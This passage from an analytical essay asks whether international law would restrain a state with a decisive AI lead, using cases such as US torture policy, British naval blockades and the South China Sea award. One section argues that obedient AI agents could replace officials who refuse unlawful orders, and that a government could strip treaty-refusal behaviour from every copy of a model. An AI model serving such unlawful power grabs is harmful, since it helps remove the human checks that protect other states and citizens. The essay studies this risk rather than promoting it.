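Voters could also punish a government for a breach if they cared about international law. Wallace (2013) tested whether they do in *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture*. In 2008 he asked 2,737 American adults whether they approved of torturing a prisoner of war for information. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Who Cares if We Violate the Geneva Convention?*, 44 per cent approved, compared with 38 per cent of those he had told that international law forbids torture. Approval fell by ten percentage points among liberals but hardly changed among conservatives.

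Wallace surveyed another 6,101 people in 2010 and varied how he described the law. Calling the rule binding made no detectable difference. But people who heard that the wording was precise were eight points less likely to approve of torture than those who heard that it was vague, and hearing that there was a high level of third-party enforcement reduced approval by five points. Conservatives responded more than liberals to both. If the same holds for AI, voters might object more to breaking an exact cap on computing power than to breaking a vague promise, even if only the promise was legally binding.

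Law can also affect opinion on a popular policy. According to OpenGlobalRights' *International law and US public support for drone strikes*, American polls between 2011 and 2014 consistently showed support for drone strikes, which both parties' leaders backed. *International law, military effectiveness, and public support for drone strikes* (Kreps and Wallace, 2016) tested legal and practical criticisms on about 2,000 American adults and found that criticism from international bodies and campaign groups could still shift opinion. *Rulers or Rules?* (Strezhnev, Simmons and Kim, 2020) describes experiments on refugee policy in the United States, Australia and India, which found that international law could influence some voters even when they heard that national leaders favored a policy that conflicted with it.

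*Preferences and Compliance with International Law* reports that appeals to international law or norms moved opinion towards compliance by between four and 20 points across several American studies. But a change of opinion on one policy does not necessarily change anyone's vote. If six people in a hundred turned against a policy and one in ten of those voted differently as a result, the government would lose 0.6 per cent of the vote.

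The effect may also be weaker when a breach would bring a large benefit. In 2017 Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which an invasion would kill 20,000 American soldiers. Nearly 60 per cent approved of dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city instead, though it would kill 100,000 civilians. OpenGlobalRights' *When it comes to drones, do Americans really care about international law?* criticises Kreps and Wallace's experiment for leaving out the risk to the country's own troops, a risk that automated weapons would reduce.

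In these experiments, participants are also simply told that an act is illegal. Real governments dispute such claims, and *Strategies of Contestation* cites research showing that their justifications affect public opinion. A government might persuade many voters that it had not broken the law.

### How the American ban on torture gave way

In a lecture in January 1998, Koh described the ban on torture as a success. Within five years, the United States was torturing prisoners. After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA wanted to use methods such as waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a prisoner's face to make him feel that he is drowning. In August 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose advice other agencies treat as binding, approved these methods. It claimed that physical pain was torture only if it was as severe as the pain of organ failure or death.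 So the officials whose job was to interpret the ban gave the CIA permission to break it. The Senate's 2014 report found that the CIA had held at least 119 people and used its harsh methods on at least 39.

Other officials resisted. In December 2002 the navy's general counsel, Alberto Mora, learned of abuse at Guantánamo Bay and began to object. The next month Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, withdrew his approval of the harshest interrogation methods there. Senior military lawyers from all the services then wrote memos opposing the Justice Department's reasoning, partly because they feared that enemies would treat captured Americans the same way. Rumsfeld nevertheless approved a shorter list of methods in April 2003.

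The ban recovered slowly. In 2004, photographs of abuse at the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq and a leak of the 2002 opinion caused an outcry. Jack Goldsmith, who by then headed the Office of Legal Counsel, doubted that legal obligation itself influences states, yet he withdrew the opinion because he thought its legal reasoning was too poor to stand. His successors secretly approved the CIA's methods again in 2005.

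The Senate voted 90 to 9 that year for a ban on cruel treatment, and in 2006 the Supreme Court ruled that the Geneva Conventions' minimum standards protected al-Qaeda prisoners. The CIA kept using its harsh methods until November 2007. President Obama prohibited them in January 2009, and in 2015 Congress limited all interrogations to the methods in an army manual. Nobody faced prosecution for using methods that the Justice Department had approved. In January 2017, Donald Trump said that he believed torture worked but that he would defer to his defense secretary, James Mattis, who opposed it.

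Internal resistance therefore had some effect, but it took more than six years to end the program. Public opinion was mixed. According to *Persuasive and Unpersuasive Critiques of Torture*, surveys between 2001 and 2009 found the most support for sleep deprivation and some of the least for waterboarding.

American courts and legislators could correct their government's policy on prisoners because elections and courts kept working throughout. A six-year delay in correcting policy might be too long in a state with a decisive AI lead. If its government used that lead to disarm rivals, a court ruling years later could not easily rearm them.

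### Military lawyers and the use of force in 2025 and 2026

The US government has since weakened some of the offices that resisted torture. In February 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to replace the top lawyers of the army, navy and air force, and said he did not want lawyers who would be roadblocks to the president's orders. That September, American forces began attacking boats that the government said were carrying drugs, and by the end of the year they had killed more than 100 people.

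NBC News reported in November 2025 that the senior lawyer at the military command responsible for the region had warned beforehand that the strikes could be unlawful killings. More senior officials overruled him. The Office of Legal Counsel had again written a supporting opinion, which treated the campaign as an armed conflict with drug cartels. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 29 per cent of Americans supported killing suspected traffickers without a court's involvement and 51 per cent opposed it, but the strikes continued.

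In January 2026 American forces attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. A few days later Trump told the New York Times, "I don't need international law," and said only his own morality could stop him. When reporters pressed him, he said his government did need to follow international law, but that this depended on how one defined it. Congress did little to restrain him. The Senate voted to take up a resolution limiting further military action in Venezuela, but blocked it a week later when Vice President JD Vance broke a tie.

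Finnemore and Sikkink treat justification as evidence that a norm exists. A government that explains why its conduct is an exception recognises that others expect something else. On this test, the ban on killing without trial still had some force in 2025, because the US government justified its campaign by calling it a war. Trump's statement is a worse sign because he did not treat the law as something he had to answer to.

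Some resistance from inside the state continued. In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the armed forces or intelligence agencies released a video reminding troops that they could refuse illegal orders. The Defense Department tried to punish one of them, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy captain, but a federal judge blocked the attempt in February 2026. The judge relied on Kelly's right to free speech, not on international law, and nobody is known to have stopped a boat strike by refusing to take part.

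The United States did all this without a decisive AI lead. Its failures of internal restraint suggest that D can be small even before a state gains such a lead, at least when the victims are foreigners and the government can find a lawyer who will approve its actions.

### China's doctrine and institutions

China has internalised some international rules too. When it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, its government reviewed more than 2,000 national laws and regulations and repealed or amended many of them. Its foreign ministry has a department of treaty lawyers. Since 1954 its leaders have presented respect for sovereignty and non-interference as central principles of Chinese foreign policy.

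But few people inside the Chinese state could use those principles against its leaders. The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 requires the state to carry out its treaties in good faith, but also forbids applying them in ways that harm China's sovereignty, security or public interest. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party. In 2017 the country's chief justice, Zhou Qiang, told judges to resist the "erroneous" Western idea of judicial independence. The army also serves the party, and its doctrine includes "legal warfare" as a way to weaken an opponent. Military lawyers' task in such a campaign is to justify what the army does.

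Chinese officers have occasionally refused orders. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Army, refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, his troops went in, and a court later sentenced him to five years in prison. Xi Jinping has since tightened his personal control. By the end of January 2026, five of the six generals who had joined him on the Central Military Commission in 2022 had lost their posts or were under investigation. The official charges mostly concerned corruption and disloyalty, but an officer who watched this would probably hesitate to object to an order.

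Public opinion may matter even without free elections, though it does not always favor restraint. Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe found in 2019 that Chinese citizens disapproved of their government more if it threatened to use force in a territorial dispute and then did nothing. Goodman and Jinks hope that when a government endorses a norm insincerely, its citizens and campaigners will eventually force it to comply. This is less likely in China, where the government can censor them. A Chinese government with a decisive AI lead would therefore probably face weaker internal limits than an American one. The difference would shrink if an American president gained similar control over officials and courts.

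### When AI does the work of officials

Rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this check by replacing the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a ruler needs. AI could remove the same check on breaches of international law, since a government would no longer need people who might refuse to carry them out.

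Suppose an unlawful attack on another state requires 100 people, each with a 2 per cent chance of stopping or exposing it. If they decide independently, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will do so. If obedient AI agents take over 95 of the jobs, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. In practice, people do not decide independently. An official legal opinion can reassure all of them at once, as in 2002 and 2025. A government can also replace those who object, but it has to identify them and find others willing to do the work. It could avoid both problems by using AI agents.

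Developers could instead build agents that refuse to breach a treaty. Such refusals might be more reliable than those of officials, who worry about their careers. But copies of one model tend to behave alike, so a government that removed the refusal from one copy could remove it from all. Whoever controlled the model's training would then hold most of the power to refuse. In February 2026 the US Defense Department broke with the AI company Anthropic, which would not allow the military to use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A government with its own models would not need a company's permission for such uses.

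The type-shift problem applies to internalised norms as much as to promises, because a leader who had always considered conquest unthinkable might reconsider once it became easy.

At first, a leading state's officials would be people who had trained before it gained its lead. Finnemore and Sikkink emphasize that professions teach their members what to value, and military lawyers who have spent 20 years applying the Geneva Conventions would not quickly forget them. But the habit of applying them lasts only if each generation trains the next. If a tenth of those remaining left each year and AI systems replaced them, about a third of the original lawyers would be left after ten years.

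## How Britain treated neutral rights while its navy was dominant

Britain had the world's strongest navy for most of the time between the Seven Years' War (1756–63) and the First World War. It could stop almost any merchant ship at sea, including neutral ships, though it had legal commitments to leave many of them alone. Its conduct is the longest available record of how a state with a commanding advantage in one kind of power treated rules that limited it.

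### The rules at sea

Neutral rights are the rights of states that stay out of a war, above all the right to keep trading with both sides. A navy at war can lawfully interrupt that trade by blockading an enemy port, closing it to ships of every nation. It can also stop neutral ships elsewhere and seize contraband, meaning goods that would help the enemy fight.

Frei (2013) explains in *Great Britain, Contraband and Future Maritime Conflict (1885–1916)* that Britain recognised two kinds of contraband. Absolute contraband, such as arms and uniforms, was only for military use. Conditional contraband, such as food and coal, had mostly civilian uses, and a navy could seize it only if it was going to the enemy's forces.

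Merchants could disguise a cargo's destination by sending it first to a neutral port. Under the doctrine of continuous voyage, a court treats the whole journey as one, so a navy may seize the goods before they reach the neutral port. During the American Civil War, an American cruiser captured the *Springbok*, a British ship heading for the Bahamas. The US Supreme Court applied the doctrine to the ship's cargo because it thought the goods would go on to a blockaded Confederate port.

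A navy had to bring captured ships and goods before a prize court, which decided whether the navy could keep them. The court belonged to the captor's own country but had a duty to apply international law.

### The Rule of 1756 and the Orders in Council of 1807

In the Seven Years' War, Britain wanted to cut France off from its Caribbean colonies. France normally reserved trade with those colonies for French ships, but the British navy made it too dangerous for them, so France let the Dutch take part. The Dutch were neutral, and Britain had agreed in a 1674 treaty to let them carry most enemy goods in wartime.

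British judges responded with the Rule of 1756, under which a trade closed to neutrals in peacetime stayed closed to them in war. Anna Brinkman's *Balancing Strategy* (2024) traces the rule to Lord Hardwicke, who heard prize appeals. In *The Commercen* (1816), the U.S. Supreme Court set out two arguments for it: that a neutral had no right to relieve France of pressure the British navy had created, and that a ship taking up a trade reserved for French vessels had in effect joined the enemy. The rule allowed Britain to seize Dutch ships without repudiating the treaty.

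American merchants later avoided the rule by landing French colonial goods in the United States, paying duty on them, and shipping them on to Europe. A British judge accepted this practice in 1800. In 1805 a higher court ruled in the *Essex* case that paying duty was not enough to break the voyage, and the navy seized many American ships whose owners thought they were obeying the law.

Britain's superiority at sea was greatest after it defeated the French and Spanish fleets at Trafalgar in October 1805. In 1806 Napoleon declared Britain under blockade, though he had too few ships to enforce it. In November 1807 the British government issued Orders in Council (decrees in the monarch's name) requiring neutral ships to call at a British port before trading with ports under French control. The government justified the orders as a reprisal, an otherwise unlawful act that answers an enemy's unlawful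 act. Lord Stowell, the leading British prize judge, upheld them on that ground in 1811. But many of the ships affected were American, and the United States had done nothing to provoke a reprisal.

Britain also used force against neutral Denmark. In September 1807 it bombarded Copenhagen and took the Danish fleet because it feared Napoleon would otherwise get the ships.

Economic pressure eventually achieved more than legal protests. The United States restricted trade with Britain, and British manufacturers who had lost American customers campaigned against the Orders in Council. The government revoked them in June 1812, a few days after the United States declared war but before the news reached London. The peace treaty of 1814 did not mention neutral rights.

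### Why Britain accepted limits in 1856

Britain next accepted a major limit on its own navy. In April 1856, after the Crimean War, Britain and six other powers signed the Declaration of Paris. It abolished privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to capture enemy merchant vessels. It made a blockade binding only if the blockading navy had enough ships to make it effective. It also protected neutral goods on enemy ships and enemy goods on neutral ships, except for contraband, so Britain gave up its old right to take enemy goods from neutral ships.

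Jan Martin Lemnitzer, in *'That Moral League of Nations against the United States'* (2013), argues that Britain accepted wider neutral rights in return for the end of privateering. Privateers were the main American weapon in any war with Britain. Hattendorf (2015), in *Power, Law, and the End of Privateering*, a review of Lemnitzer's later book, explains that the United States had a weak navy but a huge merchant fleet, which it could easily convert to attack British trade.

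The American government understood the aim and offered to give up privateering only if all merchant shipping became immune from capture in wartime. It never signed the Declaration, but the Declaration closed most of the world's ports to privateers, which ended the practice anyway. A dominant state may therefore accept a real limit if the same treaty deprives weaker states of a weapon it fears. A state ahead in AI might, for example, accept limits on its own largest models in return for a ban on cheap AI cyberweapons that others could use against it.

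### Paying for the *Alabama*

Britain also complied with a costly ruling. During the American Civil War, the Confederacy had warships built in British shipyards. The most destructive, the *Alabama*, left Birkenhead in July 1862 before the British government acted to stop it. It captured or sank more than 60 American merchant ships. The United States argued that Britain had failed in its duties as a neutral.

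Britain at first refused arbitration but agreed to it in the 1871 Treaty of Washington. In 1872 five arbitrators in Geneva awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold, roughly 4 per cent of the British government's yearly revenue. Britain paid the award, although the British arbitrator had dissented.

Britain had good reasons to comply with the Alabama award. If neutrals could build warships for a belligerent, American shipyards might one day build them for Britain's enemies, and even the largest navy could not protect every merchant ship. Canada's long border with the United States would also be hard to defend. And Britain had limited its risk by refusing to let the arbitrators consider claims for the cost of a longer civil war, which could have been many times larger than the award. The case is good evidence that a dominant naval power would obey a ruling in favor of a state that could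 retaliate, but it is little evidence of how a state that no one could hurt would behave.

### A declaration signed but never ratified

After 1815 Britain was neutral in most wars at sea and wanted to trade freely during them. Frei describes how it protested when France declared rice contraband in 1885 and when Russia listed coal and cotton as absolute contraband in 1904. During the Boer War of 1899–1902, the British government put food on its own list of conditional contraband, but dropped the plan after the Law Officers, its chief legal advisers, warned that an enemy could use the precedent against Britain.

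In 1907 a committee of lawyers and war planners proposed abolishing contraband, which would leave blockade as the only way to stop neutral trade. This would have protected British commerce when Britain was neutral. When Britain was at war, few other navies could have maintained an effective blockade. Frei concludes that officials wanted rules that would suit Britain in either position. Other governments rejected the proposal.

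The leading sea powers reached a compromise in the 1909 Declaration of London. They made food conditional contraband, put raw cotton on a list of goods that no one could declare contraband, and mostly ruled out continuous voyage for conditional contraband. The British public opposed the Declaration, and in 1911 the House of Lords blocked the bill needed to ratify it. No signatory ratified it, so it never became binding as a treaty. But the signatories had stated in its opening provision that its rules corresponded in substance to generally recognised international law.

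British planners had given up little they thought they would need. In 1904 an official memorandum had described the advantage of capturing contraband under the doctrine of continuous voyage as illusory. Once Britain was fighting Germany, which could import through Dutch and Scandinavian ports, limits on such captures became much harder to accept.

### From contraband lists to a blockade without the name

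When the First World War began, Britain and the other belligerents agreed to follow the Declaration of London in principle. On 20 August 1914, the British government changed its version so that the navy could apply the doctrine of continuous voyage to conditional contraband. The Admiralty and the Law Officers opposed this, but the cabinet overruled them. Within a few weeks, according to Frei, the navy had captured more than 50 neutral ships heading for neutral ports.

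Britain then expanded its lists of contraband. In October 1914 it moved metals from the free list to absolute contraband, and it later did the same to cotton. It also began to treat wheat and flour as absolute contraband, although it had once objected when France stopped rice shipments. In April 1916 it formally stopped distinguishing between the two kinds of contraband, and in July it withdrew from the Declaration.

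Longer contraband lists also weakened the Declaration of Paris, which did bind Britain. The Declaration protected enemy goods on neutral ships unless they were contraband, but it did not define contraband, so Britain kept to its wording while removing most of its effect. *A treatise on the law of prize* defends the new lists as justified, but accepts that they seriously limited this protection.

The law of blockade was a greater obstacle. Mines and submarines made it too dangerous to keep warships close to German ports, so the British navy controlled the exits from the North Sea instead. But under the Declaration of London, a blockade could cover only enemy coasts and had to apply equally to all nations. The British patrols met neither condition, because they stopped goods on their way to neutral ports and could not prevent Swedish ships from crossing the Baltic to Germany.

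Germany gave Britain another argument in February 1915 by announcing that it would destroy British and allied merchant ships around the British Isles, whatever happened to the people on board. In an Order in Council of 11 March, printed in The London Gazette (1915), the British government replied by claiming an "unquestionable right of retaliation" and announcing that it would stop all goods from reaching or leaving Germany, including those that went through neutral ports.

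The order did not mention a blockade, and Britain avoided the legal limits on blockades by never declaring one. *A treatise on the law of prize* notes that the English prize court heard no blockade cases during the war. Under the order, prize courts would return non-contraband goods bound for Germany to their owners, unless the government requisitioned them. They would hold or sell German exports, and usually keep the money until the end of the war. In an ordinary blockade, by contrast, owners could lose both ship and cargo.

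Reinterpreting the law in this way has advantages over openly repudiating it. In her book chapter *Sea Power and Strategy*, Brinkman (2024) cites the naval historian Julian Corbett's view that neutrals become more likely to turn into enemies as a belligerent gains command of the sea. A dominant navy therefore needs law both to justify attacks on enemy trade and to reassure neutrals that their own trade is safe. Britain could also keep condemning German submarine attacks as illegal, which would have been harder if it had rejected the law of the sea altogether.

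A leading state could treat an AI treaty similarly. If the treaty capped the computing power used in a training run, the state might divide one run into several or describe part of it as testing. It might also accuse a rival of cheating and justify exceeding the cap as a reprisal. Other governments might then argue for years about whether it had broken the treaty.

### The *Zamora* judgment

British judges did impose some limits on reinterpretation. In April 1915 a British cruiser stopped the *Zamora*, a Swedish steamship carrying grain and about 400 tons of copper from New York to Stockholm. The copper was contraband if it was ultimately going to Germany. Before a court had decided whether it was, the War Department asked for the copper under an Order in Council that required the judge to hand over captured goods if the government promised to pay their value. The judge agreed, and the Swedish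 company that was to receive the copper appealed to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, Britain's highest prize court.

In *The Zamora* (1916), the Privy Council held that the government could not prescribe or alter the law of prize by order. The Crown was a party to every prize case, so a court that followed its orders would be taking instructions from one of the litigants. International law also came from the practice and agreements of many nations, and one government could not change it alone. The judges refused to defer to the government even where that law was unclear. They accepted that a state at war could requisition goods awaiting a prize court's decision if it urgently needed them, but they found no satisfactory evidence of urgency and set aside the order requisitioning the ship's copper.

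The judgment helped to answer an American complaint. In a protest note reprinted in *Nelson's history of the war*, the US government had cited the lower court's decision in the *Zamora* case and argued that British courts bound by their government's orders could not compensate neutrals when those orders were unlawful.

But the *Zamora* ruling left the government considerable freedom. The judges said they would have to obey an Act of Parliament even if it conflicted with international law. They would also accept the facts the government gave as grounds for a reprisal, though they could still find the reprisal unlawful if it burdened neutrals unreasonably. Orders that neutrals accepted and no court declared illegal could eventually become evidence of international law. The Privy Council later upheld the March 1915 order when owners challenged it in the *Stigstad* case. The *Zamora* judgment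 therefore shows that a court can rule against its own government in wartime, but not that it will stop a policy the government considers essential.

### How far American supplies restrained the blockade

Before April 1917, Britain's treatment of neutrals depended heavily on how much it thought the United States would tolerate. American farms and factories supplied the Allies with food, cotton and munitions, and American lenders increasingly financed these purchases. In October 1915 American banks arranged a loan of $500 million to Britain and France. A year later Reginald McKenna, the British finance minister, warned that the American president might be able to dictate terms to Britain by the following summer.

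Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, wrote in his memoirs, *Twenty-Five Years* (1925), that he had sought the tightest blockade possible without a break with the United States. Cotton, for example, was useful for making explosives, but the American South depended on exporting it. Britain did not declare it contraband until August 1915, and then bought cotton to support the price.

The order of March 1915 also left room for concessions. The Spectator (1915) pointed out that the navy "may" hold up German trade through neutral ports, but did not have to, and that Grey had promised leniency. According to a later American note in *Nelson's history of the war*, the US government was at first inclined to view the measures leniently because of British assurances, but had been disappointed.

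American pressure delayed and softened the blockade but did not stop it from becoming stricter. American exports to the Allies roughly quadrupled between 1914 and 1916. In July 1916 Britain forbade its subjects to trade with more than 80 American firms that it accused of helping Germany. Congress gave President Wilson new powers to retaliate, but he did not use them. Britain's dependence on American exports gave the United States leverage, but using it would also have hurt American exporters.

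A more serious threat came in November 1916, when the Federal Reserve Board warned Americans against unsecured loans to foreign governments. Britain had to spend large amounts of gold to support the pound. Britain was rescued when Germany resumed unrestricted submarine warfare, which brought the United States into the war in April 1917.

Once the United States, the most powerful neutral, had joined the war on Britain's side, it restricted exports to the neutral countries around Germany and used their need for food to make them limit their own trade with the Germans. In March 1918 Britain and the United States requisitioned Dutch merchant ships in their ports. They promised compensation, and the Netherlands could do little except protest. The Allies also kept the blockade in place for eight months after the armistice of November 1918, partly to make Germany sign a peace treaty, though they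 let some food through from March 1919.

The change suggests that dependence on the United States had restrained Britain, but other causes contributed. The war had become more desperate by 1917, and Britain had already issued a stricter Order in Council that February, after the United States broke off relations with Germany but before it joined the war.

### Did British officials care about the law?

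In *A Scrap of Paper* (2014), the historian Isabel Hull argued that Britain took international law much more seriously than Germany did. Posner acknowledges in his review, *The Silence of the Law*, that officials debated legal details at length in confidential meetings, where they had no public to impress. Hull thinks the British blockade began within a legal framework, though she accepts that Britain stretched the definition of contraband and stopped lawful trade.

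Posner replies that most officials in every government wanted to obey the law when it served their interests and to evade it or interpret it narrowly when it did not. He adds that Britain had less reason than Germany to break the law of the sea, because that law had developed during a century of British dominance. In his view, law influenced some decisions at the margin.

John Coogan's *The End of Neutrality* (1981) is more critical of Britain. It argues that Britain destroyed the established law of neutrality and that the Wilson administration let it do so. Frei reports that Coogan interpreted the late American protests as silent approval.

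Nicholas Lambert argued in *Planning Armageddon* (2012) that Britain had planned something more drastic than a blockade, using its control of shipping, banking, insurance and telegraph cables to make the German economy collapse quickly. On his account, the government began to carry out the plan in August 1914 but soon retreated because it was hurting British business and angering the United States. Coogan later disputed that Britain had ever adopted such a plan. If Lambert is right, economic dependence kept Britain from using its most powerful weapon, and law had relatively little to do with it.

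Hull's evidence shows that some officials cared about the law. But the cabinet overruled its Law Officers in 1914, and the results for neutral trade were closer to what Coogan described. The law seems to have influenced how Britain treated individual owners, who could get a court hearing and often payment, more than whether it stopped their goods.

### How far the comparison reaches

Naval supremacy gave Britain a much smaller advantage than a decisive AI lead would give a state. Britain had a small army, produced only a modest share of world output, and imported most of its wheat. In April 1917, German submarines and other forces sank more than 800,000 tons of shipping. Other states could always threaten something Britain needed, even when they could not defeat its main fleet.

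Britain's naval supremacy developed slowly, which gave its lawyers and diplomats generations to make rules that suited it. Britain also expected to be neutral in some future wars, so it had reason to protect rights it would want for itself. A state that gained a decisive AI lead within a few years would not have had time to shape the law like this, and it might never expect to need the protection that the rules gave to weaker states. These differences suggest that such a state would comply less well than Britain did.

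The pressures of war may bias the comparison in the other direction. Britain interfered most with neutral trade when it was fighting Napoleon and, later, Germany and feared it might lose. A state with a secure AI lead would not face an enemy it feared losing to, so it might have less to gain from breaking its commitments.

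## Refusing binding rulings: the South China Sea award and the WTO Appellate Body

Britain paid compensation over the *Alabama* after arbitrators ruled against it. More recently, China and the United States have each evaded the authority of a tribunal they had accepted in advance, though neither had anything close to a decisive lead. China ignored a ruling on the South China Sea. The United States blocked appointments to the appeals court of the World Trade Organization (WTO) until it could no longer hear cases, so any member that loses a dispute can now block the ruling by appealing it.

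### How the Philippines could sue China without its consent

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives coastal states a territorial sea of up to 12 nautical miles and an exclusive economic zone of up to 200, where they control fishing and drilling. States accept compulsory dispute settlement when they join. If talks fail, either side can start a case, and if the two have not chosen the same court, the case goes to five arbitrators. A member may exclude a few subjects from this process. China joined in 1996 and in 2006 excluded disputes over sea boundaries, historic title and military activities.

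The Philippines started a case in January 2013, the year after China took control of Scarborough Shoal, a reef about 120 nautical miles from the main Philippine island. The Philippines asked which zones China could claim under the convention and whether Chinese conduct in them was lawful. It did not ask who owned the shoal or where a boundary should run, because the arbitrators could not have decided either question. China refused to take part, but the convention allows a case to continue without one of the parties. The president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea appointed the arbitrators China had declined to help choose.

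On 12 July 2016 the arbitrators ruled unanimously for the Philippines on most of its claims, according to the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI), a project of the Washington think tank CSIS. The tribunal held that China's claims to historic rights inside its "nine-dash line", which encloses most of the South China Sea, had no legal effect beyond the zones the convention allows. It also held that none of the Spratly Islands, where China had built several large bases, could naturally support a human community or an economy of its own, so each could have a territorial sea at most. China therefore had no possible claim to an economic zone around two features in the Philippine zone: Mischief Reef, where China has a base, and Second Thomas Shoal, where the Philippines keeps a few marines on a grounded ship.

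The award is legally binding on both states, but the convention provides no way to enforce it. China called it null and void, and argued that the case was really about sovereignty and boundaries. *South China Sea Arbitration at 10* (Hong, 2026) discusses these objections about consent and jurisdiction. A Lawfare article criticises some of the tribunal's evidence for not definitively showing that China had exercised exclusive rights in the areas concerned, but calls the ruling on the nine-dash line "unimpeachable". Even if China's objections to jurisdiction were reasonable, the convention lets the tribunal decide whether it has jurisdiction, and China agreed to this when it joined.

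### China's conduct since the award

AMTI's *Failing or Incomplete* compared Chinese conduct in 2019 with 11 of the tribunal's findings. China's conduct was consistent with two of them, and its position on a third was too unclear to assess. The table groups the findings and adds what China did later.

| What the tribunal decided | Chinese conduct by 2019 | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|
| China has no historic rights beyond the convention's zones | Still claimed them | Still rejects the award |
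| Scarborough Shoal and the Spratlys have no economic zones | Unclear whether it claimed any | Drew baselines for a territorial sea at Scarborough in 2024, without settling the question |
| Second Thomas Shoal is in the Philippine zone | Patrolled nearby and harassed a supply mission | Injured a Filipino sailor in a clash in June 2024, then agreed a provisional arrangement for supplies |
| The base on Mischief Reef is illegal | Kept the base | Keeps the base |
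| The Philippines may exploit oil and gas at Reed Bank | Blocked exploration, but signed a memorandum on cooperation in 2018 | Talks on joint exploration ended in 2022 without a deal |
| China must respect Philippine fishing rights in the zone and control its own boats there (two findings) | Declared a yearly fishing ban and let its boats operate | Declared the ban again in 2025 |
| Filipinos may fish at Scarborough Shoal | Mostly in line: let them fish outside the lagoon | Put up floating barriers from 2023 and declared a nature reserve there in 2025 |
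| China must not damage reefs by building islands or tolerating destructive clam harvesting (two findings) | In line on building, but harvesting had resumed after a pause | Began dredging at another reef, outside the area of the case |
| China must not create a risk of collision | Continued dangerous manoeuvres | Collisions and water-cannon attacks became common |

China acted in line with two of the findings, but this is weak evidence that the award influenced it. It had stopped building islands in the Spratlys by late 2016, but AMTI notes that it had run out of space for new landfill. It let Filipinos fish near Scarborough Shoal, apparently as a gesture to Rodrigo Duterte, the new Philippine president, who had played down the award. Duterte later claimed that he had made a secret verbal agreement with Xi Jinping to overlook Chinese fishing in the Philippine zone in return for access to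 the shoal. If so, China complied with one finding in exchange for Philippine silence about another. China restricted access again after Ferdinand Marcos Jr., who took office in 2022, began to press China over the award.

Large-scale dredging has also restarted. Pacific Forum's *The 2016 Arbitration* (2026) cites AMTI's finding that China was building an outpost at Antelope Reef in the Paracel Islands. This suggests that China had not accepted the tribunal's reasoning about damage to the sea, though it does not breach the award, which binds only China and the Philippines and did not cover that reef.

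China did hold back in some ways. Through 2025 it built nothing on Scarborough Shoal, and it did not remove the grounded ship at Second Thomas Shoal by force. The American alliance with the Philippines explains this restraint at least as well as the award does. A 1951 treaty covers armed attacks on Philippine public vessels in the Pacific, and Washington has repeatedly said that this includes the South China Sea.

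Fulcrum's *The 2016 South China Sea Arbitration Award Did Not Fail* argues that compliance is too narrow a test of the award's success. The award gave China's other neighbours a legal position they could adopt without bringing their own cases, and Indonesia cited it in a note to the UN in 2020. The award helps these states explain why they reject China's claims, but it has not stopped Chinese ships from entering their waters.

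### What China's refusal cost

Few governments penalized China directly for rejecting the award. In August 2020, four years after the ruling, the United States restricted exports to 24 Chinese companies for helping to build the artificial islands. Fourteen governments, including those of the United States, Japan and Britain, reaffirmed their support for the award in a *Joint Statement on the Tenth Anniversary* (2026). The European Union, in a separate *Statement by the High Representative* (2026), called on both parties to implement the award fully.

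The Philippines did China more harm by moving closer to China's rivals. In 2023 it gave American forces access to four more bases, and in 2025 a pact took effect that makes it easier for Japanese troops to train in the country. But Manila was responding to years of pressure from Chinese ships, and might have done the same without the ruling. The award has also complicated talks between China and Southeast Asian states on a code of conduct for the sea. *The South China Sea Arbitral Award is the Biggest Stumbling Block* (2026), from China's state broadcaster CRI, blames the Philippines for treating the award as a basis for the talks.

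Although the Philippines won the case, it faced some of the penalties we would expect the loser to face, as China penalised Filipinos who had opposed China. In 2019 Hong Kong refused entry to Albert del Rosario, a former Philippine foreign secretary closely tied to the arbitration, after he filed a complaint against Chinese officials at the International Criminal Court (Collinson 2026). In July 2025 China barred Francis Tolentino, the main author of a law setting out Philippine maritime zones. In February 2026 it barred 16 local officials from a municipality that had declared the Chinese ambassador unwelcome.

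### How the United States disabled the Appellate Body

The WTO settles disputes in two stages, as Hart and Murrill explain in a report for the US Congress. A panel decides whether a member has broken the trade rules, and either side may then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body. WTO members adopt the final ruling automatically unless all of them, including the winner, object. If the loser does not comply or offer acceptable compensation, the winner can get permission to retaliate, for example with tariffs.

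Appointments to the Appellate Body require consensus, so a single WTO member can block any of them. The United States has blocked every appointment since 2017. The body has seven seats, and three members hear each appeal. Two terms ended on 10 December 2019, leaving only one member, who left in November 2020.

The United States objects that the Appellate Body created obligations that governments had never accepted. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), from the office of the US trade representative, argue that this would subject the United States to rules that Congress has not approved. One long dispute concerned zeroing, a way of calculating duties on imports sold for less than in their home market. Suppose a company sells one item for 10 below its home price and another for 10 above, so the average difference is zero. Under zeroing, officials count the second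 sale as zero instead of minus 10, so the average is 5 and the company owes duty. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against this method, although the United States said it had never agreed to give it up.

Other governments accepted that some of these complaints had merit. A 2019 draft WTO decision would have reaffirmed that the Appellate Body could not add to members' obligations and had to finish cases within 90 days. The United States rejected the draft because it believed the decision would not ensure that judges obeyed these limits. The US complaint was therefore a serious legal argument, but it also gave the United States a reason to keep the Appellate Body closed while it used tariffs that WTO panels were likely to rule against.

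### Appeals to an empty court

WTO members cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending. A government that loses can therefore stop the case by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no sitting members. *Appeals After the Appellate Body* (Pahis, 2024) calls this a legal way to avoid an adverse ruling, because the winner can retaliate only after the full process ends, and WTO remedies do not cover earlier losses.

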